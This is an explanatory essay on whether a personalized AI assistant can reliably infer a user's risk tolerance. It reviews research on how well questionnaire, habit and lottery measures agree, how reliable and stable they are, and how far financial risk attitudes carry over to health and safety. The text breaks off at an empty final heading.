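# Can a personalized assistant reliably infer a user's risk tolerance?

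## What is risk tolerance, and how could an assistant estimate it?

Risk tolerance is how much risk a person is willing to accept for a possible gain. Psychologists and economists more often call it risk preference or risk attitude, and financial advisers have tried for decades to measure it with questionnaires. AI assistants have begun to estimate it too. They advise people on money, health and travel, and increasingly tailor this advice to information about the user. That information can include a risk profile, which is a stored estimate of the user's risk tolerance.

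Suppose a user asks an assistant whether to move her savings from a deposit account into a share fund, whether to have a back operation that usually eases the pain but occasionally makes it worse, and whether to walk along an exposed mountain ridge or take a longer path through the valley. If her profile marks her as bold, the assistant might suggest mostly shares, the operation and the ridge. If it marks her as cautious, the assistant might suggest a small holding of shares, another few months of physiotherapy and the valley path. The odds of a market crash, a bad surgical outcome or a fall are the same in both cases, and the advice differs only because the assistant gives those odds a different weight.

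### Tolerance, capacity and perception

A user's answers about risk also depend on her risk capacity, which is easy to confuse with tolerance. Risk capacity is how much loss her circumstances let her bear, whatever she is willing to accept. If she needs her savings to pay for a new roof in the spring, she cannot afford a steep fall in share prices, even if she would stay calm during one. A heart condition limits her capacity for surgery in the same way. An assistant can often establish capacity more easily than tolerance because much of it consists of facts, such as a balance, a salary or a diagnosis.

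The CFA Institute Research Foundation's *New Vistas in Risk Profiling*, written for investment professionals, criticises the industry for pursuing spuriously precise measures of risk tolerance while neglecting risk capacity, which is often the more important part of a profile. It also criticises firms for using the same few terms for different concepts, sometimes within one organisation. An assistant that finds the words "moderate risk" in a user's bank documents therefore cannot be sure what they describe. Grable's *Financial Risk Tolerance* (2017) objects to questionnaires that mix in items about time horizon or cash needs, since those answers have little to do with willingness to risk a loss.

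Advisers also consider risk need, the amount of risk a client must take to reach a goal. The CFA Institute's *Investment Risk Profiling* lists it as one of three dimensions of a risk profile, along with the client's ability to take risk and behaviour around losses. *New Vistas in Risk Profiling* calls it a mistake to start from the return a client "requires". If a user says she needs 9% a year to retire at 60, the assistant learns about her plans but not about her risk tolerance.

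Risk perception is how likely and how bad a person believes the possible outcomes to be. The clearest evidence that it can change independently of risk tolerance comes from the financial crisis. *Risk Tolerance and Circumstances* (Weber and Klement, 2018) describes a survey of clients of a British online broker, repeated every three months from September 2008 to June 2009. Each time, the clients split an imaginary £100,000 between the UK stock market and a safe asset paying 4%, rated how risky the market looked, and said how far they agreed with statements such as "I am a financial risk taker". By March 2009 the average share placed in the market had dropped from 56% to 46.5%. The clients' descriptions of themselves had hardly changed, but they saw the market as riskier, and that was the main reason they put less into it.

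An assistant that had only the allocations would have concluded that these people had become less tolerant of risk. The mistake matters because the two cases call for different advice. Someone with low tolerance should probably hold fewer shares, while someone who overestimates the danger may first need better information.

### Tolerance as a number

O'Donoghue and Somerville (2018), in *Modeling Risk Aversion in Economics*, describe the standard economic approach, expected utility. In this model people dislike risk because each extra unit of wealth is worth less to them than the one before. To value a gamble, the model converts each outcome x into a utility u(x), multiplies it by its probability and adds up the results. One convenient and widely used form of u is constant relative risk aversion:

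u(x) = x^(1−γ) / (1−γ), and u(x) = log x when γ = 1

The risk-aversion coefficient is written γ (gamma). A person with a γ of zero cares only about the average outcome. Someone with a positive γ accepts a lower average outcome to reduce risk, while someone with a negative γ accepts a lower average to take more risk.

Suppose the user has a 50:50 chance of living on either 50 or 150 thousand a year for the rest of her life, an average of 100. The sure income she would find exactly as good as this gamble depends on γ. If γ is 1, the average of log 50 and log 150 is about 4.46, which is the log of 87, so the sure income is about 87. If γ is 2, the formula reduces to −1/x. The average of −1/50 and −1/150 is −1/75, so the sure income is 75.

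| γ | Sure amount judged equally good | Given up to avoid the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 93 | 7 |
| 1 | 87 | 13 |
| 2 | 75 | 25 |
| 5 | 59 | 41 |

Suppose someone offers her a guaranteed 80 instead of the gamble. If her γ is 1, she should refuse, because the gamble is worth 87 to her. If her γ is 2, she should accept, because the gamble is worth less than 80 to her. An assistant that estimates her γ as 1 when it is 2 will therefore give her the wrong advice on the largest financial decision of her life, and it couldn't detect the error by checking its arithmetic.

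O'Donoghue and Somerville note that economists and psychologists have found various problems with expected utility as a description of how people choose. The user's other two questions raise a more basic problem, because x is an amount of money and the assistant has no scale for converting back pain or a fall from a ridge into a value of x.

### Three families of measures

*A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) covers 358 of the instruments researchers have built to measure risk tolerance and groups them into three families.

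Propensity measures ask people how willing they are to take risks. The best-known item comes from the German Socio-economic Panel, a large household survey, which asks respondents whether they are generally willing to take risks or try to avoid them, on a scale from 0 to 10. In *Individual Risk Attitudes*, Dohmen, Falk and colleagues (2009) analysed answers from about 22,000 adults and found that the most common was 5 and that roughly 7% chose 0. Dohmen and colleagues point out that because the question doesn't specify stakes or probabilities, two people with the same tolerance may answer differently if one of them thinks the world is more dangerous.

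Frequency measures record how often a person does risky things. One item in Bagaïni and colleagues' collection is the number of times the respondent drank alcohol in the past week. Such counts are concrete, but they reflect opportunity and addiction as well as appetite for risk. A person without a car, for example, cannot report reckless driving.

Behavioural measures score what people choose in a set task, usually with money. In *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, Holt and Laury (2002) devised a widely used example, a list of ten choices between two lotteries. Option A pays $2.00 or $1.60, and the riskier option B pays $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher prize is 10% for both options in the first row and rises by 10 percentage points with each row, reaching 100% in the last. Nearly everyone starts with A and switches to B further down the list. Someone who cares only about the average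 payoff chooses A four times. Six choices of A imply a risk-aversion coefficient (γ) between 0.41 and 0.68, and nine or more imply a γ above 1.37, the most risk-averse class.

The experiment itself gives reasons to treat estimates from the list with care. In the first round, 28 of the 212 subjects went back to A after choosing B, which no single value of γ can explain. Under constant relative risk aversion, multiplying every prize by 20 should not change anyone's choices. But when Holt and Laury paid the 20-fold prizes in cash, 39% of subjects took the safe option seven times or more, compared with 17% at the original stakes. When the 20-fold prizes were hypothetical, the figure was only 15%. So a γ estimated from small prizes may understate how cautious the same person is with real savings, and asking a hypothetical question about large sums would not correct this. Lottery tasks also depend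 on skill with numbers, and they cover only financial matters such as investment, insurance and gambling; none in the collection is about surgery.

### How to tell whether a measure is any good

Psychologists treat any test score as the sum of a true score, which can't be observed directly, and measurement error. Reliability is the share of the variation in people's scores that is not random error. It ranges from 0, where all the variation is random error, to 1, where none of it is.

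Bagaïni and colleagues put the average reliability of propensity measures at 0.61. In Dohmen and colleagues' data, answers to the 0–10 question had a standard deviation (a measure of their spread) of about 2.4. If the question is as reliable as the average propensity measure, the typical error in one answer is 2.4 × √(1 − 0.61), or about 1.5 points. A user who answers 5 could plausibly have a true score from 2 to 8, a range that includes both people most advisers would call cautious and people they would call bold.

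Researchers often study reliability by giving people the same measure twice. The test-retest correlation shows how closely the two sets of scores are related, from 0 for no relation to 1 for the same ordering and spacing. Mata, Frey and colleagues (2018), in *Risk Preference*, stress that this figure concerns people's positions relative to one another. If a recession lowered everybody's answer by two points, the correlation would still be 1. That shift wouldn't matter to a researcher comparing people, but an assistant relying on its user's earlier answer would have a profile two points too high.

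Convergent validity is the degree to which different tests meant to measure the same thing give similar results for the same people. Grable adds that scores for financial risk tolerance should not correlate with something unrelated, such as an interest in gardening.

Predictive validity is how well a measure forecasts what people later do. Grable reports a modest guideline, under which a correlation between score and behaviour is useful above 0.35 and problematic below 0.11. A correlation of 0.35 accounts for about 12% of the differences in behaviour, which may be enough to improve a bank's decisions over thousands of clients but leaves a lot of room for error about any one of them. The match between question and behaviour also matters. Dohmen and colleagues found that the general 0–10 question was related to all the behaviours they checked, including holding stocks, self-employment and smoking,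 but smoking was most strongly related to the question about health risks. The data on those behaviours came from the same survey as the answers, so the result is better evidence of a link in the present than of an ability to forecast.

### The routes open to an assistant

The simplest way to estimate a user's risk tolerance is to ask. The German Socio-economic Panel already has wording that suits the user with three questions, since it also asks respondents to rate their willingness to take risks separately in financial matters, with their health, and during leisure and sport. Answering these three survey questions takes under a minute, though each answer carries the kind of error worked out above.

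An assistant can also look for evidence of risk tolerance in conversation. A user who mentions lying awake over her pension, or jokes about the last time she got lost above the tree line, has given something like an answer to a question about risk propensity, but without a rating scale. It is hard to know whether such a remark reflects her tolerance for risk, her perception of it, or just a bad week.

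Observing behaviour has recently become much easier. Since May 2026, subscribers in the United States have been able to connect bank accounts, credit cards, investment portfolios and loans to ChatGPT, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants ChatGPT to see your bank account*. By November, Anthropic's Claude offered account access as well, according to Chen's *Claude Personal Finance vs. ChatGPT Finances* (2026). These records resemble a frequency measure but are more accurate. They show what the user did with her money, which also reflects her income, her habits and her employer's pension defaults.

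Guessing risk tolerance from demographics requires no cooperation from the user. In the German survey, women, older people and shorter people were less willing to take risks, but gender, age and height together explained only about 12% of the variation in answers. A much longer list of characteristics, including income, wealth, education and religion, explained 17%. A difference between groups can also reflect how large they judge the risks to be, rather than their attitude to risk. Weber and Klement report a study of 560 students in which women were less inclined than men to take financial risks, but also judged those risks to be greater. Once the researchers allowed for that, the difference in attitude disappeared.

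Language models make such guesses when given a persona. *Investor risk profiles of large language models* (2026) reports that GPT, Gemini and Llama all gave the highest risk scores to the youngest investors and notably higher scores to wealthier ones. Among the Germans surveyed, the correlation between household wealth and stated willingness to take risks was just 0.06, so the models may well have been scoring capacity for risk rather than willingness to take it.

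The last route is to recall a profile stored earlier. This saves the user from repeating herself but carries forward any mistake in the original estimate. Digital Watch's *OpenAI tests financial data integration in ChatGPT* notes that users can disconnect accounts and delete financial memories.

A reliable estimate of risk tolerance, by any of these routes, should meet three conditions. Different measures should roughly agree about the user, which is already in doubt because the average correlation between measures in Bagaïni and colleagues' collection was 0.17. The estimate should also stay stable between when the assistant forms it and when it uses it, unless the user has changed. And it should predict choices that she would endorse on reflection, which is a stricter demand than predicting what she will do. For example, counts of smoking have a reliability of 0.91, far above the average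 for any of the three families. An assistant could learn from such a count, with great confidence, that a user smokes 20 cigarettes a day, but if she has been trying to quit for years, it would be wrong to conclude that she accepts the risk.

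## Do different measures of the same person agree?

The average correlation of 0.17 between measures comes from 28 of the long-running surveys that Bagaïni and colleagues collected. In each of these, the same people completed at least two measures of risk tolerance in the same round of interviews, so they had no time to change between measures. The researchers correlated every possible pair from the same round, separately for men and women and for each ten-year age group. They dropped any correlation based on fewer than 30 respondents, which left 65,432.

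How well two measures agree depends heavily on which families they belong to. On average, two propensity measures correlate at 0.41, two frequency measures at 0.21 and two behavioural measures at 0.20, while measures from different families correlate at about 0.1 or less. Correlations range from around −0.2 for some combinations of family and area of life to 0.8 for others, and they are usually highest between measures that share both a family and an area of life. *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability* (Zhu, Shou and Smithson, 2025) gives 0.5 as the conventional minimum for two measures of the same thing, and even the average for propensity measures is below that.

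### Sorting users into three groups

Suppose an assistant sorts its users into three equal groups (cautious, medium and bold), first by how they describe themselves and then by how they choose in a lottery task. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, the correlation between them determines how many users land in the same group both times.

| Correlation between the measures | Users in the same group on both | Share of users bold on one measure who are cautious on the other |
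|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% |
| 0.1 | 36% | 29% |
| 0.2 | 39% | 26% |
| 0.41 | 46% | 17% |
| 0.7 | 58% | 7% |

If users are sorted into thirds by how they describe themselves and again by the lotteries they choose, a correlation of 0.1 puts 36% of them in the same third both times, compared with 33% by chance. Of the users who describe themselves as bold, 29% choose lotteries like the most cautious third. If the user with the savings, the bad back and the mountain walk calls herself a risk-taker, an assistant can infer almost nothing about how she would choose from Holt and Laury's list of lotteries, and it could infer almost nothing about her self-image from those choices.

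Real classifications can appear to agree more than this. Zhu and colleagues cite a comparison by Grüner and colleagues of Holt and Laury's list, another lottery task and the German panel's general question. Each measure classified people as risk-averse, risk-neutral or risk-seeking, and any two measures gave the same label to 55% or 56% of participants. But these labels do not divide people into equal groups. If two unrelated measures each classify 70% of people as risk-averse and split the rest evenly between the other two labels, more than half of people will get matching labels by chance.

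### A general factor, and the tasks that don't share it

Bagaïni and colleagues compared measures using surveys that mostly included only a few each. Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, instead gave 39 measures to the same 1,507 people. The participants, aged 20 to 36, spent a day in a laboratory in Basel or Berlin. They completed 22 propensity scales and eight frequency scales, covering habits like smoking, drinking and gambling. They also did eight behavioural tasks, seven of them for real money, which yielded nine scores. Some tasks were plain lotteries and others were more like games, such as one scored by how many times participants pumped a virtual balloon.

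After adjustment for age, sex and study centre, self-reported propensity measures correlated with one another at 0.20 on average, and behavioural measures at only 0.08. The average correlation between the two types was 0.06. Habits such as smoking correlated slightly more with self-reported propensity (0.13) than with behaviour in the tasks (0.03).

Correlations capture only straight-line relationships, so the researchers also used a cruder test. They ranked everyone from 1 to 1,507 on each measure, then averaged each person's ranks within each family of measures. The less the measures in a family agree, the more these averages cluster near the middle. The averages for the behavioural tasks clustered almost as tightly as random rankings would.

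Frey and colleagues then looked for a general factor of risk preference, modelled on the general factor in intelligence research. People who do well on verbal puzzles also tend to do well on spatial ones, and a single underlying score can explain much of this pattern. In the statistical model, each measure could depend on one general factor, called R, and on narrower factors that only some measures share.

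The researchers found a general factor, R. The full model accounted for 31% of the variation in scores. R accounted for 61% of that, or about 19% of the total, and seven narrower factors accounted for the rest of the 31%. Comparable models account for about 50% of the variation in intelligence tests and 62% in measures of mental illness, so R is real but fairly weak. It explained some of the variation in many of the self-descriptions and reported habits, including smoking, but little or none in the behavioural tasks. The only factor that several of those tasks shared was a narrow one for choosing between lotteries. When the researchers applied a stricter rule for including measures, 13 of the 39 remained, none of them behavioural.

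Participants completed the measures in a fixed order, with the self-descriptions together, which could have inflated the agreement among the self-descriptions. R might then reflect only a habit of answering questionnaires consistently. Frey and colleagues reply that the behavioural tasks also came one after another and still disagreed. They also cite research on impulsivity, where self-reports correlate at about 0.5 with descriptions by people who know the person, while tasks correlate at about 0.1. Friends' descriptions may partly reflect what the person says about herself, but friends have also watched her behave.

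R is the best candidate so far for a single number describing a user's general attitude to risk. An assistant would have to estimate R by asking a range of questions about the user's attitudes and habits, because a lottery game would reveal almost nothing about it.

### Paid tasks also disagree with one another

Economists have traditionally trusted paid choices more than self-descriptions, because anyone can claim to be brave when no money is at stake. But *The risk elicitation puzzle* (Pedroni et al., 2017, cited in Bagaïni et al.) found that paid tasks agree poorly with each other, both in people's behaviour and in the parameters of models that describe it. This weakens the case for blaming self-descriptions for the gap between the two kinds of measure.

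*The Convergent and External Validity of Risk Preference Elicitation Methods* (Bokern, Linde and colleagues, 2023) reviews several similar results from ordinary populations. Menkhoff and Sakha gave paid tasks to 760 people in rural Thailand. Different kinds of task correlated at 0.03 to 0.10, while two versions of the same kind correlated at 0.44. Galizzi and colleagues studied 661 people in the UK and found correlations of 0.12 to 0.19 between different kinds of task and 0.67 between two lottery lists that differed only in their stakes. In both studies, people were fairly consistent as long as the format of the task stayed the same.

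Those correlations concern how people rank relative to one another. Charness and colleagues, in a study that Bokern and colleagues also describe, compared levels of risk tolerance by using different methods on different groups within a representative Dutch sample of 1,122 people. On average, the methods implied different levels of risk aversion. An assistant's choice of task may therefore partly determine whether it stores a γ of 1 or 2 for a user, and that difference can reverse the advice, as with the guaranteed 80.

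Changing how people learn the odds can reverse their choices, an effect psychologists call the description–experience gap. *Decomposing Intolerance of Uncertainty* illustrates it with a choice between $3 for certain and an 80% chance of $4. When people read the odds, most take the $3. When they learn the odds by clicking two buttons and seeing what each pays, most prefer the gamble. Under the standard formula, a person with a γ of about 0.22 would value the two options equally. An assistant would therefore estimate most people's γ at above 0.22 if it described the gamble and below 0.22 if it let them try it out.

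A recent meta-analysis found that the gap between choices from description and choices from experience persists even when the odds people experience match the odds described. Researchers had first attributed the gap to limited sampling, because people who click only a few times may never see a rare outcome and give extra weight to the latest results. An assistant that tells a user the chance of a market crash and asks what she would do is measuring her choices from description. If she has watched her own fund rise and fall for fifteen years, she learned about the same risk from experience, and her answer may not match what she does with the fund.

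### Is the disagreement only measurement error?

Noise in two measures makes them look less alike than the things they measure. If a user's answer to a question wobbles by a point or two at random, it cannot line up perfectly with anything else. The low correlations might therefore reflect poor instruments, with a single risk tolerance behind them all. Psychologists have a standard formula for removing this effect, which Zhu and colleagues set out:

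true correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of measure A × reliability of measure B)

If both measures have a reliability of 0.5, the observed correlation is only half the true one.

Bagaïni and colleagues' averages give a rough idea of how much this correction matters. Average reliability is 0.61 for propensity measures and 0.25 for behavioural ones. Dividing a correlation of 0.1 between the two families by √(0.61 × 0.25), or 0.39, raises it to about 0.26. The average correlation among behavioural measures rises from 0.20 to 0.80. On these figures, noise could account for most of the disagreement among behavioural measures, but not for most of the disagreement between behavioural and propensity measures.

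A better correction uses each study's own data, but it requires duplicates, which are two versions of the same measure given to the same people. If the random errors in two versions of a lottery task are independent, the versions correlate only because both reflect people's true scores. A correlation of 0.5 between them then means that half the variation is noise, and researchers can correct for it by dividing the task's correlation with any other measure by √0.5. An observed correlation of 0.20 becomes 0.28, or more if the other measure is noisy too. In practice, researchers use a regression in which each duplicate filters out the noise in the other.

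Bokern and colleagues applied this method to 4,282 working people in the Netherlands who completed two online surveys in May and June 2020. The participants worked through three kinds of lottery list, all related to Holt and Laury's. In another task, they divided €75 between an earlier payment that was certain and a later one that might not arrive. One participant in five received real money, €77 on average. Everyone also rated their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10, in general and with their finances, career and health.

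| Measures compared | Raw correlation | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Different kinds of lottery list | 0.29–0.45 | 0.60–0.88 |
| Lottery lists and the €75 task | 0.20–0.22 | 0.30–0.39 |
| Different self-ratings | 0.35–0.62 | 0.53–0.94 |
| Paid tasks and self-ratings | 0.07–0.26 | 0.11–0.39 |

The objection is therefore partly right. The lottery lists measure much the same thing once the noise is removed, and the general and financial self-ratings are nearly interchangeable, with a correlation of 0.94. But the €75 task remains loosely related to the lists, although both involve risking small sums. Paid tasks and self-ratings correlate at no more than 0.39, so they share at most about 15% of their variation.

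*Reassessing Qualitative Self-Assessments and Experimental Validation* (Chapman, Ortoleva and colleagues, 2025) found an even wider gap among 1,950 American adults. It compared the general self-rating with the sure sum that people considered as good as a lottery with real payouts. The correlation was 0.13 after correcting for measurement error with duplicate measures. The self-rating was more closely related to how much money people gave away in another task (0.19) than to how they valued the lottery. Chapman and colleagues treat the paid choices as the standard and conclude that the self-rating mostly reflects other things, but the correlation alone would equally support trusting the self-rating instead.

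Asking the same question twice may underestimate the noise in the answers. Chapman and colleagues repeated the question about 20 minutes later in the same survey, and someone who remembers her first answer will repeat it, mistakes included. They estimated the noise in the self-rating at 18%. If the true figure were 39%, as Bagaïni and colleagues' average for propensity measures implies, the corrected correlation would still be only about 0.15. Repeating a question also doesn't remove habits that affect both answers. For example, a user who always picks the middle of a scale will look reliable when asked again. Chapman and colleagues found that people with lower scores on a test of reasoning were more likely to answer 0, 5 or 10, whatever the topic.

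Bagaïni and colleagues tested whether pairs of reliable measures agree better than pairs of unreliable ones. They found hardly any difference, with reliability explaining less than 1% of the variation in how well pairs agreed. This is compatible with the Dutch results, in which Bokern and colleagues roughly doubled some correlations by removing noise, because they were estimating how strongly a particular pair would correlate without noise, rather than comparing agreement across pairs. One would expect reliability to make little difference across pairs if many of the measures have little in common. For example, a precise count of cigarettes will not agree with a precise lottery score if smoking and gambling on lotteries have different causes.

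Propensity and frequency measures also show this. Their average reliability is almost identical, 0.61 and 0.60, yet propensity measures agree with one another about twice as well as frequency measures do. The figure of less than 1% probably understates the role of noise somewhat, because noise shrinks a correlation in proportion to its size, while the researchers' model treated reliability as adding or subtracting a fixed amount. But their result is compatible with the Dutch one, because noise hides a good deal of agreement between similar measures and very little between dissimilar ones.

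### From one area of life to another

Two factors mattered more in Bagaïni and colleagues' analysis. Whether two measures came from the same family explained 7.5% of the variation in agreement, and whether they concerned the same area of life explained 11.2%. An assistant that knows how a user feels about financial risk would need to estimate how much of this carries over to her back operation and her mountain walk.

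Psychologists built the Domain-Specific Risk-Taking scale, or DOSPERT, on the assumption that people's attitudes to risk differ from one area to another. Its current version has 30 questions and produces separate scores instead of one total. Frey and colleagues included six of these scores, for investment, gambling, health, recreation, ethics and social life, among their 39 measures. R linked the different areas, but separate factors for health, finance, recreation, traffic and work remained after the model accounted for it. Two users with the same general tolerance can therefore differ systematically in the risks they take with their money and their health. Frey and colleagues suggest that people may see different risks and benefits in each area, in which case some of the difference is in how they perceive risk.

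In the Dutch self-ratings, the correlation between risk-taking with money and with health was 0.46 in the raw answers and 0.70 after correction. Xu and colleagues, cited by Zhu and colleagues, found similar correlations of 0.48 to 0.54 between people's attitudes to monetary and medical risks. These correlations are substantial, but they are averages over people. With a correlation of 0.46, about one in six people in the boldest third with money would be in the most cautious third with health.

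The level differs as well. In their first survey, Bokern and colleagues' participants rated their willingness to take risks at 5.5 in general, 4.3 with their finances and 3.3 with their health. An assistant that copied the financial answer into a health profile would overstate the average person's tolerance by a point, and one that copied the general answer would overstate it by more than two. (The survey took place during the first coronavirus lockdown, when people may have felt unusually protective of their health.)

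Bokern and colleagues also compared the ratings with people's behaviour. They calculated how much each behaviour changed with a one-standard-deviation rise in each rating, controlling for income, age and other characteristics and correcting for noise.

| Behaviour | Change with the financial rating | Change with the health rating |
|---|---|---|
| Owning investments | +11 percentage points | +1 point, indistinguishable from zero |
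| Being self-employed | +9 percentage points | +6 percentage points |
| Keeping distance from others in the lockdown | −0.16 standard deviations | −0.29 standard deviations |
| Washing hands as recommended | −0.11 standard deviations | −0.26 standard deviations |

People with higher financial risk ratings were somewhat less careful about infection. The health rating was about twice as informative about this behaviour, but it did not predict who owned investments. The investment and employment data came from official registers, while participants reported their own distancing and handwashing, so some of the link between health ratings and health behaviour may come from people wanting to appear consistent.

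### Evidence from insurance and pensions

Self-ratings have no financial consequences, so economists have looked for people who make several decisions in different areas with money at stake. *How General Are Risk Preferences?* (Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues, 2012) studies 12,752 employees of Alcoa, an American aluminium producer. The company redesigned its benefits in 2004, and many employees had to make new choices. Each person studied had chosen a level of health, prescription drug, dental, short-term disability and long-term disability insurance. Each had also decided how much of their contributions to a 401(k), a workplace pension account, to put in the two safest funds.

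Employees who accepted more risk than their colleagues in one kind of insurance tended to do so in the others. The correlation was 0.59 between the two disability policies, 0.40 between health and drug insurance, and 0.23 between health and short-term disability insurance. The pension choice was nearly unrelated to all five insurance choices, with correlations between 0.03 and 0.06. Adjusting for predicted and actual claims changed the pattern little, which suggests that it wasn't simply due to people in poor health wanting more insurance of every kind.

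Einav and colleagues read these correlations more favourably than their size might suggest, because even if every employee had a single, fixed risk tolerance, the correlations would be below 1. Each insurance plan comes in only a few versions, at different prices, so a moderately cautious employee may sensibly choose the top level of one and the bottom level of another. Even employees' health insurance choices in 2003 and 2004, before and after the redesign, correlated at just 0.20, which makes the average of 0.19 across all pairs of decisions respectable. Choices in the other areas also predicted an employee's insurance far better than age, sex, income and other characteristics did. For the pension, however, the five insurance choices explained 0.4% of the variation in how people invested, while personal characteristics explained 4.3%.

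The researchers then asked how many employees could have made all six choices with one level of risk aversion. Their model allowed for employees as a group misjudging the risks in any area, so it tested only whether each employee kept the same position relative to the others. Just over 30% did, even though all six decisions were about money and came from the same employer. Some of the inconsistency may well come from employees misreading the options or not thinking about them, since the pension choice was more closely related to insurance among older, better-paid and more financially sophisticated staff.

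A harder test is whether people show the same level of risk aversion in different areas. In *Are Risk Preferences Stable Across Contexts?*, Barseghyan, Prince and Teitelbaum (2011) examined how American households chose the deductible, the part of a claim that the customer pays, on their car and home insurance. A low deductible protects against a small loss, so one can calculate a household's risk aversion from the extra price it accepts for that protection. They rejected the hypothesis that households had the same risk aversion for both kinds of insurance. Many were more risk-averse about their homes than about their cars. The calculation assumes that households know their true chances of a claim and maximise expected utility, so the difference could also arise because people overestimate the danger to their homes. An assistant working from the same records would also have trouble distinguishing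 risk aversion from overestimated danger.

The size of the stakes seems to matter too. Barseghyan, Teitelbaum and Xu (2018), in *Different Contexts*, compared households' deductibles on three kinds of property insurance with the coverage limits they chose on two kinds of liability insurance. The households that were more cautious in one choice tended to be more cautious in another when the stakes were similar in size, but not when they were very different. Neither wealth nor access to credit appeared to explain this. An assistant's profile based on small purchases may therefore fail to predict how the same user would handle her life savings, even though both involve money.

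### Can a financial profile serve for health or safety?

How well a financial profile predicts a user's attitude to health risks depends on where the profile came from. If it is the user's rating of her own willingness to take financial risks, it is somewhat useful. Assuming that financial and health ratings are equally noisy, the raw and corrected Dutch correlations imply that a single financial rating accounts for about 32% of the differences between people in their underlying attitude to health risks, and a single health rating for about 66%. Asking one direct question about health is therefore about twice as informative, and it takes only a few seconds.

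An assistant also shouldn't infer one risk attitude from another by chaining correlations. A user's financial rating may correlate with her general attitude to risk, and her general attitude with her attitude to surgery, without her financial rating predicting her attitude to surgery. Chapman and colleagues show that even when two measures correlate at 0.9, one can rise with a third quantity while the other falls. With correlations of 0.1 to 0.5, a chain of two or three steps doesn't guarantee that the first and last measures are even positively correlated.

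A risk profile based on the user's financial accounts is an even weaker guide to her other decisions. At Alcoa, how employees invested their pensions predicted almost nothing about how they insured their health, although both were financial decisions. None of these studies compares investments with decisions about surgery or mountain paths, but a closer relationship there would be surprising. An assistant therefore has no good reason to recommend an operation or a riskier path more strongly because the user holds mostly shares.

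## How much does a person's risk tolerance change over time?

An assistant may still be relying on a user's answer about how much risk she will take with her savings nearly a year, or even five years, after she gave it. Two retests give some idea of how stable such answers are.

The Federal Reserve's Survey of Consumer Finances asks people how much financial risk they are willing to take when they save or invest. They pick one of four statements, from taking substantial risks for substantial returns to taking no risk at all. Interviewers asked the same households in 2007 and 2009. In *Same Person, Different Advice*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) analysed the 3,712 households in which the same person answered both times. The two sets of answers correlated at 0.47. In 2009, 41% chose a different statement, and 7.5% moved by two or more levels.

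Bakshi and colleagues also used a retest from Frey and colleagues' laboratory study in Basel and Berlin, in which 171 participants rated their willingness to take financial risks from 0 to 10, then rated it again six months later. The correlation between the two ratings was 0.57, and 36% of participants changed their rating by two points or more. If a user resembles these participants and answers 7 in January, there is about a one-in-three chance that she will answer 5 or less, or 9 or more, in July.

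A longer gap between tests makes surprisingly little difference to how consistently people describe their own risk tolerance. Mata and colleagues pooled published retests and found a correlation of about 0.5 between answers given five years apart, and hardly less for answers ten years apart. For choices between lotteries, the five-year correlation was only about 0.2, though that estimate is very uncertain. For comparison, the Big Five personality traits, such as extraversion and conscientiousness, have a correlation of about 0.6 over ten years.

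### Telling error from real change

A correlation of 0.5 after two years can arise in very different ways. People's tolerance might never change while their answers vary at random, or they might answer precisely while their tolerance drifts. Bagaïni and colleagues separated these possibilities with a model that Anusic and Schimmack (2016), in *Stability and Change of Personality Traits, Self-Esteem, and Well-Being*, developed for other psychological characteristics. Random error lowers the correlation equally whether people answer again after a month or after ten years, while drift lowers it further as time passes. For a gap of t years, the model can be written as:

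retest correlation = reliability × (1 − change × (1 − stability^t))

Here, "change" is the share of reliable differences between people that comes from factors that shift over time, and "stability" is how well those factors persist from one year to the next.

The table compares two hypothetical measures. One has a reliability of 0.5, and the risk tolerance it measures doesn't change. The other has a reliability of 0.9, but 80% of the reliable differences between people come from factors that change over time, and these factors have a yearly stability of two-thirds.

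| Gap between answers | Noisy answers, fixed tolerance | Precise answers, drifting tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 2 years | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 years | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| 10 years | 0.50 | 0.19 |

A single retest after two years cannot show whether people's risk tolerance changed or the measure is noisy. The self-descriptions that Mata and colleagues pooled look much more like noisy measures of a fairly fixed tolerance, because the correlation between earlier and later answers is already modest after a short gap and then barely declines.

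Bagaïni and colleagues had far more data, with 74,264 retest correlations for 358 measures, from 579,114 respondents and gaps of up to 20 years. Using this model, they estimated average reliabilities of 0.61 for propensity measures, 0.60 for frequency measures and 0.25 for behavioural measures. Reliability varies widely among frequency measures, from 0.91 for smoking to 0.18 for ethical risks. It varies much less among propensity measures, from 0.66 for recreation to 0.52 for work, and among behavioural measures, from 0.33 for investment to 0.21 for insurance.

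The reliable part of the scores seems to change similarly over time in all three families. As a rough check, dividing Mata and colleagues' five-year correlations by these reliabilities gives 0.82 for self-descriptions (0.5 / 0.61) and 0.80 for lotteries (0.2 / 0.25). In both cases, about four-fifths of what the measure reliably captured remains after five years. A lottery score is therefore a poor basis for a long-term profile mainly because it is an unreliable measurement to begin with.

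A well-designed behavioural task may be much more reliable than average. *Measuring time and risk preferences* tested two choice tasks and reports high reliability, with results that were very stable over time. Reliability also differs between surveys, perhaps partly because of the quality of data collection. Which survey the data came from explained 18.8% of the variation in Bagaïni and colleagues' retest correlations, while the length of the gap between tests explained only 6.8%. An assistant can't assume that its own questions are as reliable as those in a published study, and would have to ask some of its users the same questions twice to find out.

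Age also affects how stable risk tolerance is. When people describe their own risk tolerance, their ranking relative to others is most stable in middle age and less stable among the young and the old. Reports of smoking, drinking and drug use show a similar peak, but behavioural tasks do not. A stored profile is therefore likely to go out of date sooner for a user of 22 than for one of 50. Stability hardly differs between men and women.

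Bagaïni and colleagues applied the same model to earlier data on personality and found that self-reports of risk tolerance are somewhat less stable than the Big Five traits and self-esteem. Mata and colleagues had found them more stable than self-esteem. Behavioural tasks were less reliable than every other measure in Bagaïni and colleagues' comparison, including questions about people's current emotions.

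The model cannot distinguish measurement error from changes that come and go between interviews. If a user is surveyed during a timid week after a car accident, and not again until a year later, her timidity looks the same in the data as a mistaken answer. Anusic and Schimmack found that measures of emotion were less reliable than measures of personality, which they attribute to passing influences such as mood. Some of what researchers count as error in studies of risk tolerance may likewise be a real but brief change in how much risk people would accept.

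### How much of the changed answers is error?

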